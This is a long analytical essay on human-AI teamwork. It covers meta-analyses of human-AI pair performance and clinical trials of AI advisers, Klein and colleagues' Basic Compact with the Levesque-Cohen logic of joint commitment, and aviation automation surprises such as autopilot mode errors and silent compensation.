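Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected experiments on a wide range of tasks, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106 such experiments, with 370 comparisons, and put the results on a common scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

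The pairs did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64). They did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the average pair failed by Woods's standard. Because the analysts identify the better partner from the results, luck slightly inflates that partner's measured performance, and the real shortfall may be somewhat smaller.

The average hides a sharp division. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the pair fell well below it (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both outcomes with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

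| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. The people checking hotel reviews were little better than chance at spotting fakes, and they had to rely on the same poor judgment to decide whether the AI was wrong.

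Pairs showed a performance loss when they chose between fixed options, and seemed to show a gain when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain was not statistically significant, since only 34 comparisons involved creative work, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Researchers had put much effort into explanations and confidence ratings, but neither had a significant effect on average.

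In more than 95% of these systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision, which is very close to Woods's hypothetical consultant. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence for his prediction that this arrangement would disappoint, but poor evidence about the partnerships he recommended. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those pairs slightly outperformed the better partner working alone (g = 0.22), but with so few results the true effect could easily be negative.

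*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, a hint that the problem might go away with time.

### What newer models changed

Some of the best later experiments come from medicine, where researchers have run randomised trials with practising doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In the first, by Goh and colleagues in 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In 2025 the same group found that GPT-4 did help doctors decide how to manage patients, but doctors using it took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In 2026 Everett and colleagues compared doctors who received the AI's view as a first opinion with doctors who received it as a second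 opinion. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that they did better than the AI alone.

So doctors now gain more from the advice than they did in the first trial. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions before and after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The net benefit was large, but the physicians were still poor filters in Woods's sense, since nearly half of their initial errors remained. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports similar correction rates, between 35% and 47% of each physician's initial errors. Accuracy improved whether the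 AI's input arrived during the physician's own reasoning or after it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) also found a benefit in ordinary practice. Physicians who rated the records of real consultations found 12.7% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had an AI adviser. When AI models did the rating, the reduction was larger, about 20%. The physicians' figure is safer to quote, though they agreed with one another only modestly about what counted as an error.

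In the broadest test, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. It covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and almost all the studies were new. As in their earlier meta-analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the pairs again did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18).

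Better models have not changed the result, at least on average. The data don't establish that they have made the shortfall worse, because the two intervals overlap and the studies differ in many ways. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out the most unusual experiments, the new figure shrank to −0.20. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the new analysis, and the human authors checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Because they accepted only peer-reviewed work, many of the models were already old by the time of the analysis. But there is little reason to expect a stronger model to close the gap by itself, because improving the AI raises the score that the pair has to beat and makes more tasks resemble the hotel reviews.

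How people learn to use the AI may matter more. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. They found that the typical study lasted one session, offered no practice and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. When people received explanations but no feedback, pairs did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). When people received both, pairs tended to do better than that partner (g = 0.30), though the interval included zero.

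That would explain why explanations have had disappointing results, since a person can't learn which explanations to believe without finding out which answers were correct. However, none of the studies varied the feedback within one experiment, so something else about those ten papers may account for the difference. Feedback alone is not enough. Bartlett and McCarley told participants after every image whether they had been right, and the participants still did worse than the aid. Berger and colleagues found no benefit from feedback when there were no explanations. Many professionals would also have trouble getting feedback. For example, a doctor may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right, or may never learn.

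### When the machine is better alone

A machine that decides better without a person's help should decide alone when the decisions are frequent and well defined, their outcomes are easy to check, and their errors are about equally serious. Woods's standard gives no reason to keep a person who lowers the score in such cases. Taking the person out of the hotel-review task would raise accuracy from 69% to 73%, so insisting on a joint decision seems to protect the person's role at the expense of the result.

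In many decisions, such as the radiology and bail cases that Vaccaro and colleagues mention, a rare error can do enormous harm. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy may be worth having if he prevents a few of the worst mistakes. But anyone who keeps a doctor in the process for this reason should measure how many dangerous errors the doctor stops. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations did not remove the effect.

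In an experiment, "AI alone" also includes work done by people. The researchers have chosen the cases, written down the relevant facts and made sure that each case has an answer they can score. In a clinic, somebody has to notice that the patient's story doesn't fit and ask another question. That person is the data gatherer Woods described, and a comparison that supplies the data can't measure how well the machine would do without one.

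It therefore makes sense to treat the job as several decisions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends asking, for each task, which partner has proved more competent, which has information the other lacks, when to accept the AI's recommendation automatically and when a human must review it. Some tasks would then involve no person. Woods's standard can still apply to the whole arrangement, even where it is the wrong test for each decision. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that pairs did better where they divided the labour, but this was an exploratory comparison between studies and doesn't prove that the division caused the improvement.

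A person and a program can be more accurate together than either is alone, as an invented example shows. A hospital has 1,000 scans, 800 routine and 200 unusual. A program reads 98% of the routine scans correctly and 70% of the unusual ones, while a radiologist reads 95% and 90%. The program alone would get 924 right and the radiologist alone 940. If the program reads the routine scans and the radiologist reads the unusual ones, they get 964 right without discussing any scans. But somebody has to sort the scans first. If half of the unusual ones go to the program by mistake, and the radiologist gets 100 routine ones in their place, the total falls to 941, only one more than the radiologist would get right alone.

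## The agreement to work together, and whether a machine can enter it

The radiologist and the program that split 1,000 scans between them never had to deal with each other. In their chapter *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (finished in 2004, published in 2005) call this parallel work. They contrast it with joint activity, in which the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. They start from the psychologist Herbert Clark's theory of conversation, extend his ideas to relay races, motorway traffic and American football, and then ask what those ideas imply for machines.

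### What counts as joint activity

A joint activity may last a minute, like buying something in a shop, or years, like writing a research paper with a co-author. Either way, it has to meet both criteria, intention and interdependence.

The requirement of interdependence rules out many activities that look like teamwork. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not performing a duet. If two researchers each write half of a paper and staple the halves together, they have worked in parallel. Army units that set out on related missions at agreed times, but have no further effect on one another, are also working in parallel.

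The intention criterion requires the parties to aim at something that none of them could produce alone. Klein and colleagues quote Woods: "It's not cooperation if either you do it all or I do it all." The parties don't have to enjoy the work or choose it freely. People may work together because none of them has all the skills, they hope to catch each other's mistakes, they like the company, or their boss told them to.

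Neither criterion mentions a common goal. In 2001 Klein defined coordination as an attempt to reach a common goal by following a script that everyone understands. He and his co-authors later dropped that definition because it fits a relay team but not a conversation or a busy road. People in a conversation may want different things from it, and drivers are heading to different places.

### The Basic Compact

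What holds the parties together is the Basic Compact, an agreement to take part in the joint activity and to do the work of coordinating it. The agreement is usually tacit. It commits each party to four things:

- to align its goals with the others' to some degree, usually by relaxing a short-term aim of its own for the sake of a longer-term one;
- to look for and repair any loss of common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share;
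- to act predictably enough for the others to plan around it;
- to tell the others before it drops out.

People can keep the compact without goodwill. Two people in an angry argument keep it by taking turns and answering each other's points, for as long as both want the argument to continue. Keeping the compact takes effort, because signalling, watching one's partners and clearing up misunderstandings all take time from the task. Klein and colleagues call this time and effort the coordination cost.

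People also have to keep renewing the compact, which can be strong or weak. Members of an international peacekeeping force may find it hard to maintain because they come from different armies and cultures. Some such teams make simpler plans because they know they could not carry out complicated ones together.

### Two cars in convoy

Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere nearby, so he will follow her until he recognises the road. Alice gains nothing from the arrangement, but she has to slow down, pay attention to the car behind, stay in line when the traffic is heavy and give up a shorter route because it is more complicated.

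Klein and colleagues adapted this example from *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991). *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) had already used it to show that a convoy needs more than two drivers with good intentions. Suppose Alice intends to lead as long as Bob follows, Bob intends to follow as long as Alice leads, and both know this. If Alice then realises that she doesn't know where Bob lives, she has no reason to go on leading, and nothing in the arrangement stops her from speeding away. If Bob recognises the road, he can pull over to enjoy the scenery without considering how Alice will interpret it.

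The arrangement can fail even if neither of these things happens, because each driver knows that either could. If Bob stops with engine trouble, Alice might conclude that he has recognised the road. Bob might also keep driving a failing car for fear of losing Alice, because he doesn't know that she would stop for him.

Levesque and his co-authors, who were computer scientists, wanted a definition of joint commitment that would prevent such failures. They wrote it in formal logic, using mutual belief. Alice and Bob mutually believe something if both believe it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. The obvious definition of joint commitment, that they share a goal and keep it until they mutually believe that they have achieved it or never will, fails if Alice alone discovers that the goal is impossible. As a rational agent she has to give it up at once, before she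 and Bob have reached any mutual belief about it. Since the definition requires both of them to keep the goal until then, it implies that they were never committed.

Levesque and colleagues solved this with a weaker kind of goal. Alice has a weak goal that something should come true if one of the following holds:

- she doesn't believe that it is true yet, and wants it to become true;
- she believes that it is already true, and wants Bob and herself to believe this mutually;
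- she believes that it never will be true, and wants Bob and herself to believe this mutually.

Alice and Bob are jointly committed to a goal if they mutually believe that they haven't achieved it and that both want to, and if each can count on the other to have at least the weak goal from then on. The commitment lasts until they mutually believe that they have achieved the goal, that they never will, or that their reason for pursuing it no longer applies.

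The duty to give notice follows from this definition. A driver who privately learns that the goal is achieved or hopeless drops it, but acquires a new goal of telling the other driver. Levesque and colleagues proved that this new goal lasts until both drivers know. They also showed that neither driver may leave just because he suspects that the other has left. Klein and colleagues present notice as one of several responsibilities under the compact, but in the logic it is what distinguishes a joint plan from two separate plans that happen to fit together.

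The proof assumes that the parties can always reach mutual belief, and that they never change their minds about what is impossible. Two drivers who lose sight of each other at a junction may have no way to reach mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues suggest an escape clause, such as a time after which the commitment expires. This works if the drivers agreed on the time before they set off.

Klein and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to arrange a Basic Compact by proxy. If a friend arranges the convoy, Bob may not be sure that Alice has agreed to it. When she turns into one side street after another, he may decide that she is lost and leave, while she circles back to look for him. Most people who use automation are in Bob's position. They have made no agreement with the machine, because its designers acted as the go-between. They have to work out what it will do for them and when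 it will stop, and the pilots of the 737 MAX didn't even know that the software was there.

### Strangers on a motorway

Drivers on a motorway have never met and share no goal except to avoid an accident. Yet a driver who glances away from the road trusts the driver in front not to stop suddenly. Drivers signal before they change lanes, and may pump their brakes to warn the driver behind of a problem ahead. Klein and colleagues see a Basic Compact here too, in which everyone agrees to follow the rules. A driver rushing a passenger to hospital may have good reason to break the compact. He switches on his emergency blinkers to warn the others that they can no longer predict what he will do.

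Cohen and Levesque used the same example to argue the opposite, that ordinary traffic involves no teamwork even though the drivers act at the same time and the rules of the road coordinate them. Klein and colleagues agree that the drivers are not a team, so the disagreement is about how little is enough for a compact. Traffic clearly meets the interdependence criterion, but it barely meets the intention criterion, because the drivers are not trying to produce anything together and some may obey the rules only for fear of the police. Cohen and Levesque draw the better line if the question is what the parties owe each other. Alice owes Bob an explanation if she disappears, but a driver leaving the motorway only has to signal. The motorway is still a useful example because it shows how well people can coordinate with partners they know almost nothing about.

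### Leaving without notice

People often have good reasons to abandon a joint activity. The Basic Compact typically fails when one party leaves and the others believe it is still taking part. They keep relying on work that nobody is doing, and they misread what they see, as Alice does when she takes Bob's breakdown as a sign that he knows the way.

How quickly people notice that one of them has stopped cooperating depends on how closely their work is linked. In a relay race, everyone can see that a runner has not taken the baton. In a conversation, people notice when somebody stops taking turns or looking interested. In American football, the centre passes the ball back to the quarterback to start a play, so either would notice at once if the other stopped cooperating. The two offensive tackles play at opposite ends of the line, so a lapse between them could go unnoticed for much longer.

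Automation can produce a similar failure without abandoning anything, by silently correcting a growing fault, as Bainbridge warned. When ice builds up on a wing, the crew may not find out until the autopilot can no longer compensate and they have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to handle. A human co-pilot would probably have mentioned much earlier that keeping the aircraft level was taking more and more effort.

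### The ten challenges

The ten challenges of 2004 restate this theory as tasks for people who build software agents and robots. They were originally a single list, but each mainly concerns one of the four requirements for joint activity. One of these requirements is directability, the ability of one party to deliberately change what another is doing.

| Requirement | Challenge, with its original number |
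|---|---|
| Basic Compact | 1. The agent takes on the duties of the compact, including the upkeep of common ground. |
| | 10. All members of the team help to keep coordination costs down. |
| Mutual predictability | 2. The agent has an adequate model of what the others intend, what they are doing and how the work is going. |
| | 3. People and agents can predict one another's actions. |
| | 5. The agent makes its status and intentions obvious to its teammates. |
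| Directability | 4. People can redirect the agent as conditions and priorities change. |
| | 7. The agent can take part in negotiating goals. |
| | 8. Planning software lets people and agents develop and revise a plan together. |
| Common ground | 6. The agent observes and interprets its teammates' signals of their status and intentions. |
| | 9. The agent helps to direct attention to what matters, without flooding people with messages. |

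To meet the first challenge, an agent has to understand and accept the joint goals and its role in reaching them. It also has to signal when it is unable or unwilling to continue, and understand the same signal from others.

In 2004, software agents that worked only with one another could already keep part of an agreement to work together. Their programmers, drawing on work such as Cohen and Levesque's, gave them an explicit model of shared intentions. When one agent failed, the model required it to notify the others, so the programmers didn't have to write a separate rule for every kind of failure. Klein and colleagues described this as limited success in a limited world. They thought no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of compact people make with one another.

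### The argument from coordinative asymmetry

Billings and Woods gave one reason for doubt, which Klein and colleagues report and develop. People and machines differ greatly in what they can contribute to coordination, a gap known as coordinative asymmetry. Billings and Woods thought this gap would always make human-machine teams difficult to design.

To coordinate, partners have to judge whether someone is struggling, what a pause means and whether this is a good moment to interrupt. People do this partly by imagining what they would think in the other person's place. That tells them little about a machine, which doesn't make decisions the way they do. The machine usually can't read them at all, and in 2004 few agents could interpret their operators' signals with any understanding. The people on the team therefore have to make up for whatever the machine misses, as well as do their own work.

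Billings and Woods were sceptical of one possible response, building a machine that watches its user and adapts. Klein and colleagues explain that a more adaptable machine is also less predictable. If a machine keeps changing its behaviour to suit its user, the user may become reluctant to change hers, because she no longer knows what she would be adjusting to.

The step about reading people depends most on the technology of the time. The conflict between adapting and being predictable will last longer, because it arises even when a machine reads people well. But people also adapt to one another, and they cope because they can usually see or ask why a colleague has changed what they're doing. A machine that made its reasons equally plain would reduce the problem. The argument therefore shows only that these teams will be difficult to design while machines read people badly or change their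 behavior without explanation, not that they always will be.

### Clancey's objection

William Clancey, a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, objected to the language of teamwork. In *Roles for Agent Assistants in Field Science* (2004), he used two studies of explorers at work to argue that machines could assist people but not collaborate with them.

The first used transcripts of about an hour and a half of an Apollo 17 excursion on the Moon. While Gene Cernan and Jack Schmitt collected rocks, Bob Parker spoke to them from Mission Control. He wrote down the numbers of their sample bags, gave them directions and warned them when they would have to leave. Cernan asked Parker where to find a can and later a set of bags, although Schmitt was close by and knew the answers. A crew on Mars could not get this help from Earth, because a message and its reply would take 10 to 40 minutes.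 Clancey proposed giving the job to software, which he thought could act as an assistant.

In the second study, Clancey filmed scientists in 1999 at Haughton Crater in the Canadian Arctic. A biologist collected samples from a lake while a companion held the boat steady, suggested things to pick up and helped store them. The companion was an assistant, because none of this was his own research. On another day the biologist walked along a ridge with a geologist. The biologist was looking for rocks with organisms living inside them, and the geologist was studying the crater. The geologist identified rocks for the biologist, who checked that the geologist could spare a bag before using it. When both wanted the same piece of rock, the geologist kept it and the biologist settled for a photograph.

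From these cases Clancey argued as follows:

1. Collaborators do more than carry out tasks that someone has given them. They negotiate goals and roles, and merge what each contributes.
2. To do this, each needs a personal project, with interests that he brings to the work and can defend. Each also needs enough empathy to respect the other's project.
3. Only a being that can form concepts, including the concept of another conscious being, can have such a project or such empathy.
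4. The machines of the time could not form concepts.

Clancey concluded that "assistant" was the right word for existing machines, although he left open what later ones might do. He also insisted on the word for a practical reason. A colleague had built a database for scientists that listed robots under "All Persons", and Clancey thought that a design that began with this confusion would suffer from it throughout. He wanted designers to study how people work together and then ask what help they need, rather than imagine a superhuman teammate and train people to put up with it.

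The first two premises define collaboration very narrowly. Clancey says that he could not collaborate with his own physician, and that shop workers who restock the shelves are not collaborating with the owner. He thinks drivers in a convoy are only coordinating, or at most cooperating. He even hesitates over the two scientists on the ridge, describing them at one point as collaborating on the biologist's rocks and later as "not a team".

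Someone can accept this definition and still think that a machine could be a party to a Basic Compact. The man in the boat was not a collaborator in Clancey's sense, but the biologist could fairly have complained if he had let the boat drift without saying anything. Parker's job is a clearer example. He once interrupted the astronauts' conversation to remind them of their priorities, probably, as Clancey notes, because he had heard no sign that they were working on them. A program that took over his job would have to follow the crew's progress, judge when to interrupt, and tell them if it could no longer keep the record. An assistant has these duties under the compact just as a collaborator does.

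The third premise matters more, because the compact requires its parties to intend something and it is not obvious that a machine can. In the logic of Levesque and colleagues, an intention is a goal that an agent keeps until it believes that it has succeeded, that it can't succeed or that the reason for trying has gone. This definition doesn't require consciousness, and they say that their agents may be robots. But Clancey holds that a machine without a conscious self has no project to commit, however reliably it behaves.

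Levesque and colleagues' account is more useful for design. Bob needs Alice to keep leading him and to tell him if she can't, and an engineer can test whether a machine would do the same. No such test would satisfy Clancey, because his objection is about what lies behind the behaviour. He may still be right about collaboration, but a designer can't use his argument to predict which machines will leave their users stranded.

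### A guide for design

Klein and colleagues did not claim that machines were teammates in the full sense. They sympathised with Clancey's argument and thought few researchers would dispute that working with a machine differs greatly from working with a person. They kept the words "teamwork" and "collaboration" because these ideas might help designers build automation that surprised people less often. They also warned against copying human teams too closely, as if an engineer insisted that aeroplanes flap their wings because birds do.

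This is a fair defence, but it makes the idea of a team depend on its results, and in 2004 there were few. One came from Sarter and her colleagues, who had designed tactile signals that let operators keep track of what the automation was doing without interrupting their other work. A designer could have come up with these signals without thinking about teams. Still, comparing the machine to a colleague draws attention to the right fault, which is that people can't tell when the machine does something important.

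Klein and colleagues imagined future agents that could enter into a diminished form of the compact, as a young child can. Elsewhere the same group also compared such agents to novices. They expected the agents to take language and events too literally, anticipate badly and miss nuance. They also pointed out that a child's help does not always reduce the adult's work. When a five-year-old helps with the dishes, the adult stops washing and starts supervising, which may be just as tiring.

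### Which of the limits remain

Klein and colleagues illustrated literal-mindedness with the route planners of their day. A traveller could ask for the fastest route, the shortest route or one that avoided motorways, but not for the least confusing one, because that depends on what she already knows of the area and which landmarks she would recognise. Machines no longer have this limit in the form Klein and colleagues described. A traveller can ask a current language model for the least confusing route, and it can reply with a question about which parts of the town she knows. The 2025 primary-care study also supports this, because its AI reduced treatment errors in ordinary consultations, which an adviser as literal-minded as the old route planners could hardly have done.

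Poor anticipation is harder to judge, because most studies of people working with AI measure whether the final decision was right, not whether the AI foresaw what its partner would need next. In the 2026 co-reasoning study, physicians benefited even from AI input that came after their own reasoning, so the AI didn't have to pick the right moment to help, whereas a partner in an operating theatre or a cockpit often does.

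For the compact, sensitivity to nuance includes noticing that a partner is tired, confused or about to give up. Language models can discuss such things intelligently when someone describes them, but that doesn't show that they notice them unprompted during a shared task. Xu's framework calls for such monitoring, but a design is not evidence that current systems do it well. Billings and Woods distrusted this kind of monitoring. On the present evidence, the old claim that machines are literal-minded is out of date, while the claims about anticipation and nuance are neither confirmed nor refuted.

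The comparison with a child has also become misleading since 2004. A child is worse than the adult at washing dishes, so the adult can easily see what needs doing again. In many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the AI was better at the task than the person supervising it. An AI partner can now be an expert at the task while perhaps still a beginner at coordination, and its user may be unable to correct its work.

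### From challenges to machine requirements

Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) give a later list of the same length in *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics*. Eight of the nine authors worked at Ohio State University, where Woods had his laboratory when he helped write the 2004 chapter, and the ninth worked at the company Charles River Analytics. They complained that forty years of work in their own field, cognitive systems engineering, had produced plenty of design advice but little large-scale effect, partly because researchers had not put the advice into a form that designers and other decision-makers could use.

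Morey and colleagues responded with ten "machine requirements", which they call partial and preliminary. They intend these to lead to heuristics, or rules of thumb, for joint activity. Designers already use heuristics to check whether a product is easy to use. The new ones would apply to machines that behave less like tools and more like active partners.

The main change is in who the list is for. The 2004 challenges were largely a programme for researchers, who could leave a challenge open for decades, although the original group also hoped designers would use them as a blueprint. A customer can write a requirement into a contract, and a designer can check it before the product is sold. Morey and colleagues are probably right that the field needed requirements, since a manufacturer can easily praise the idea of a Basic Compact and then ignore it.

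But some of the original challenges, such as mutual predictability and limiting the effort of coordination, are hard to turn into requirements for a machine because they were demands on the whole team. The same autopilot may be predictable to a captain who has flown with it for ten years and baffling to one who started last week, so inspecting the autopilot alone can't show that it meets such a requirement.

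## Mutual predictability between people and machines

Klein and colleagues treat predictability as a relation between partners, because whether a machine is predictable depends partly on who is trying to predict it. Two parties are mutually predictable if each can foresee the other's actions well enough to plan its own. A pilot has to know what the flight computer will do after a new command, and the computer needs some model of what the pilot is trying to achieve. Partners also have to estimate how long an action will take, how much skill it needs and how difficult it will be.

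People learn to predict one another partly through scripts, which are the usual sequences of steps in a kind of work. A script can make even silence informative. If the staff in an operating theatre always call out when a patient's blood pressure drops, a surgeon can take their silence to mean that the pressure is steady. People can also predict a colleague by imagining themselves in the colleague's place, but this tells them little about a machine, so they depend more on scripts when they work with machines. They get into trouble when the designers had a different script in mind from the one they are following.

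### Reliability and predictability

A machine is reliable if it does what its designers specified every time, and predictable if the people who work with it can foresee what it will do. A heater that always leaves the room two degrees colder than its setting is unreliable but predictable, because its owner soon learns to set it two degrees higher. A machine that is reliable but unpredictable to its users is more dangerous.

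In January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. According to *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000), the crew wanted to descend at 3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which their entry meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, and it carried out that command. At 150 knots, a 3-degree descent needs only about 800 feet a minute.

Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, created the same confusion in a simulator. They asked 12 airline pilots to fly landing approaches using the mode that holds an angle. During one approach, an experimenter switched on the mode that holds a rate of descent, and the aircraft began to descend too fast. Ten of the pilots failed to detect this before the aircraft was significantly off its path. The experiment shows that professionals can miss this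 mistake even while watching their instruments, but because it staged only one error, it can't show how often airline crews make it.

When researchers showed designers such breakdowns, some replied that the system had "performed as designed", or that it was logical and other people just didn't understand it. Woods and Sarter (1998) collected these replies in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. The replies may well be true, but they address only the machine's reliability, and a machine with no fault can still surprise its users. Woods and Sarter found that automation surprises are most likely when the machine acts without an immediately preceding command, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

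### Observability

Better feedback is one way to make a machine predictable. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, say that designers should aim for observability, which means that people can see what a machine is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the work. A machine can also be predictable because it does few things and people have used it often, which is why most people can predict a lift without seeing its controls. Training and fixed procedures help too, but they help least when a machine does something unusual, which is when people most need to see what is happening.

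Woods and Sarter use "observability" for the mental work people must do to get meaning from data. Their test is whether a display helps people notice more than they were looking for. A machine can therefore show its data on a screen without being observable. Olson, for example, reports a simulator study from his doctoral research in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the flight computer page containing evidence of an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

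A display has to pass this test because of how pilots now watch their instruments. Olson explains that pilots in highly automated cockpits have largely given up the general scan they once used. They check particular indications to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect, so they tend to miss anything they had no reason to look for. The current mode appears as a short label on the main flight display, and one pilot told Woods and Sarter that he could always miss a change unless he stared at the label.

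Woods and Sarter thought that small improvements to these labels would achieve little. They wanted displays that mark changes of mode, show what should happen next and when, and let a pilot spot an abnormal pattern at a glance. The moving map, which shows the aircraft's route ahead, already did much of this for direction. Woods and Sarter thought an equivalent display for height would be much harder to design.

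### What people's resourcefulness hides

Cockpit automation is hard to follow, yet accidents are rare. Olson gives a rate of fewer than two per million departures. Christoffersen and Woods explain such records by arguing that many joint systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate and cooperate poorly. When one of these systems fails, investigators tend to blame human error, even though human adaptability had kept it working until then.

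Woods and Sarter had heard from pilots and training managers about this hidden work, which does not appear in safety records. Pilots warned one another about features that could "burn" them. Airlines restricted the use of some functions, and instructors relied on fixed recipes more than they liked. One comment was that the most important thing to learn about the automation was when to switch it off.

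The claim is hard to test because one can credit people with every success and blame the machine for every failure. It also can't explain all good results. Olson credits automation with much of the improvement in aviation's safety and efficiency, and in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people often made an AI less accurate than it was alone. But if people are covering for a machine, its poor cooperation should become visible when they have too little time or knowledge to compensate, and researchers can check for that.

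### A late change of runway

Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, created such conditions by having pilots fly complete missions in an A320 simulator. In one test, described by Klein and colleagues, air traffic control clears the aircraft to land on runway 24 Left and sets altitude limits for several points along the way. The pilot enters the runway and the limits in the flight computer. After an equipment failure, the controller changes the landing to the parallel runway, 24 Right. When the pilot enters the new runway, the computer accepts it but also deletes the altitude limits, which still apply. The only sign of the deletion is that two indications disappear from the displays.

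Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what the computer had done. The other 14 eventually noticed, but only 2 of them corrected the problem before the aircraft exceeded the limits.

Most of those who noticed did so too late because crews usually discover such problems from the behaviour of the aircraft rather than from the displays, as Woods and Sarter had already observed. Suppose an aircraft flying 4 miles a minute is 3,000 feet above the limit for a point ahead. A pilot who notices 12 miles before that point has three minutes and can descend at 1,000 feet a minute. A pilot who notices at 4 miles has one minute, and will need some of it to work out why the aircraft is too high.

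The pilots expected the computer to act as a human colleague would. A co-pilot who heard about the new runway would know that the altitude limits had nothing to do with the equipment failure, and would keep observing them. If he thought they no longer applied, he would say so. Pilots who assumed the computer would do the same could reasonably conclude from the lack of a message that nothing else had changed.

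The A320's designers may have had a good reason for the deletion. Olson explains the same behaviour in the flight computer of the Boeing 757 and many other Boeing aircraft. A change of runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which makes the old altitude limits inappropriate. Boeing's designers therefore assumed that the pilot would want to build a new descent, since the computer could not detect his intention or prompt him for it. The assumption is wrong when the pilot is only moving to a parallel runway. Olson doesn't discuss the A320, though its designers faced the same choice.

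The pilots misjudged what the computer would do because its designers had misjudged what the pilots would want. If the computer had always kept the old limits, the error would have occurred instead on flights that landed in the opposite direction. The computer could have prompted the pilot to specify which case applied, or shown the planned descent graphically, so that the missing limits were obvious.

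The researchers staged the runway change, so the test does not show how often this happens in normal flying, but real crews have had the same problem. ASRS, NASA's reporting system for aviation safety, warned pilots that the computer may drop altitude restrictions after a runway change, and published accounts from two A320 crews and one 757 crew. It advised pilots to recheck every point and restriction after changing any part of a route. These checks add to the work people do to compensate for the machine, at one of the busiest times of the flight.

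Sarter and Woods concluded that mode errors and automation surprises still occurred on this advanced aircraft, and that pilots now had more opportunities to intervene late or not at all. They tentatively attributed this to the system's greater autonomy and the closer links between its parts.

### Silent compensation

The computer deleted the altitude limits all at once, but a machine can also become unpredictable gradually, while everything appears normal. When ice forms on one wing, the aircraft starts to roll towards the side that has lost lift. The autopilot applies an opposing correction, which grows as the ice builds up, but the crew sees only that the wings are level. If the autopilot reaches its limit or the crew switches it off, the pilots must suddenly supply the whole correction themselves, which researchers call a bumpy transfer of control.

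Olson describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine off San Francisco while flying too high for the other three to maintain its altitude. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot used more and more force to keep the wings level, and the crew could not easily see how much. When they disconnected it, they were surprised by how large their control inputs had to be. The aircraft fell 30,000 feet and suffered structural damage before they regained control. Anyone watching the wings would have predicted that they would stay level, and would have been right until the crew took over.

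The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds when the autopilot has used a certain share of its authority, the range of control it is allowed. Suppose countering ice buildup uses another 5% of this range every minute, and ordinary gusts use half of it for a few seconds at a time. An alarm set at 40% gives the crew twelve minutes before the autopilot reaches its limit, but it also sounds in harmless gusts. Raising the threshold to 90% prevents these false alarms but leaves the crew only two minutes. In signal detection theory, moving the threshold changes the response criterion without improving sensitivity. A better alarm would need more information, such as how long the correction has lasted and whether it is still growing.

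Woods and Sarter wanted feedback that became stronger in stages as the machine approached its limits. They also warned against adding a separate alarm for each newly discovered problem. When something goes wrong, a crew already has more to monitor and discuss, and each extra alarm takes attention away from that work. Designers have also tried a sound that plays whenever the automation is active, but users usually remove it because it annoys them.

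The tactile signals developed by Sarter and her colleagues do not need a fixed threshold. Operators can feel the automation at work and concentrate on whatever seems unusual in the circumstances. For example, a pilot who knows the air is smooth has reason to wonder why the autopilot is so active. Klein and colleagues call this approach successful but give no figures. Its usefulness probably also depends on the signal having little to convey, since a vibration can easily indicate that something has changed but not why.

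### Attention management

In attention management, partners direct one another's attention to what matters without overwhelming one another with messages. People often check how busy a colleague is before they interrupt. Klein and colleagues cite a study of mission control at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where flight controllers talk over shared audio channels. A controller who needed a colleague on another subsystem first listened to that colleague's channel to judge whether her question could wait. Staff in an emergency call centre made similar judgments by watching what the other person was doing.

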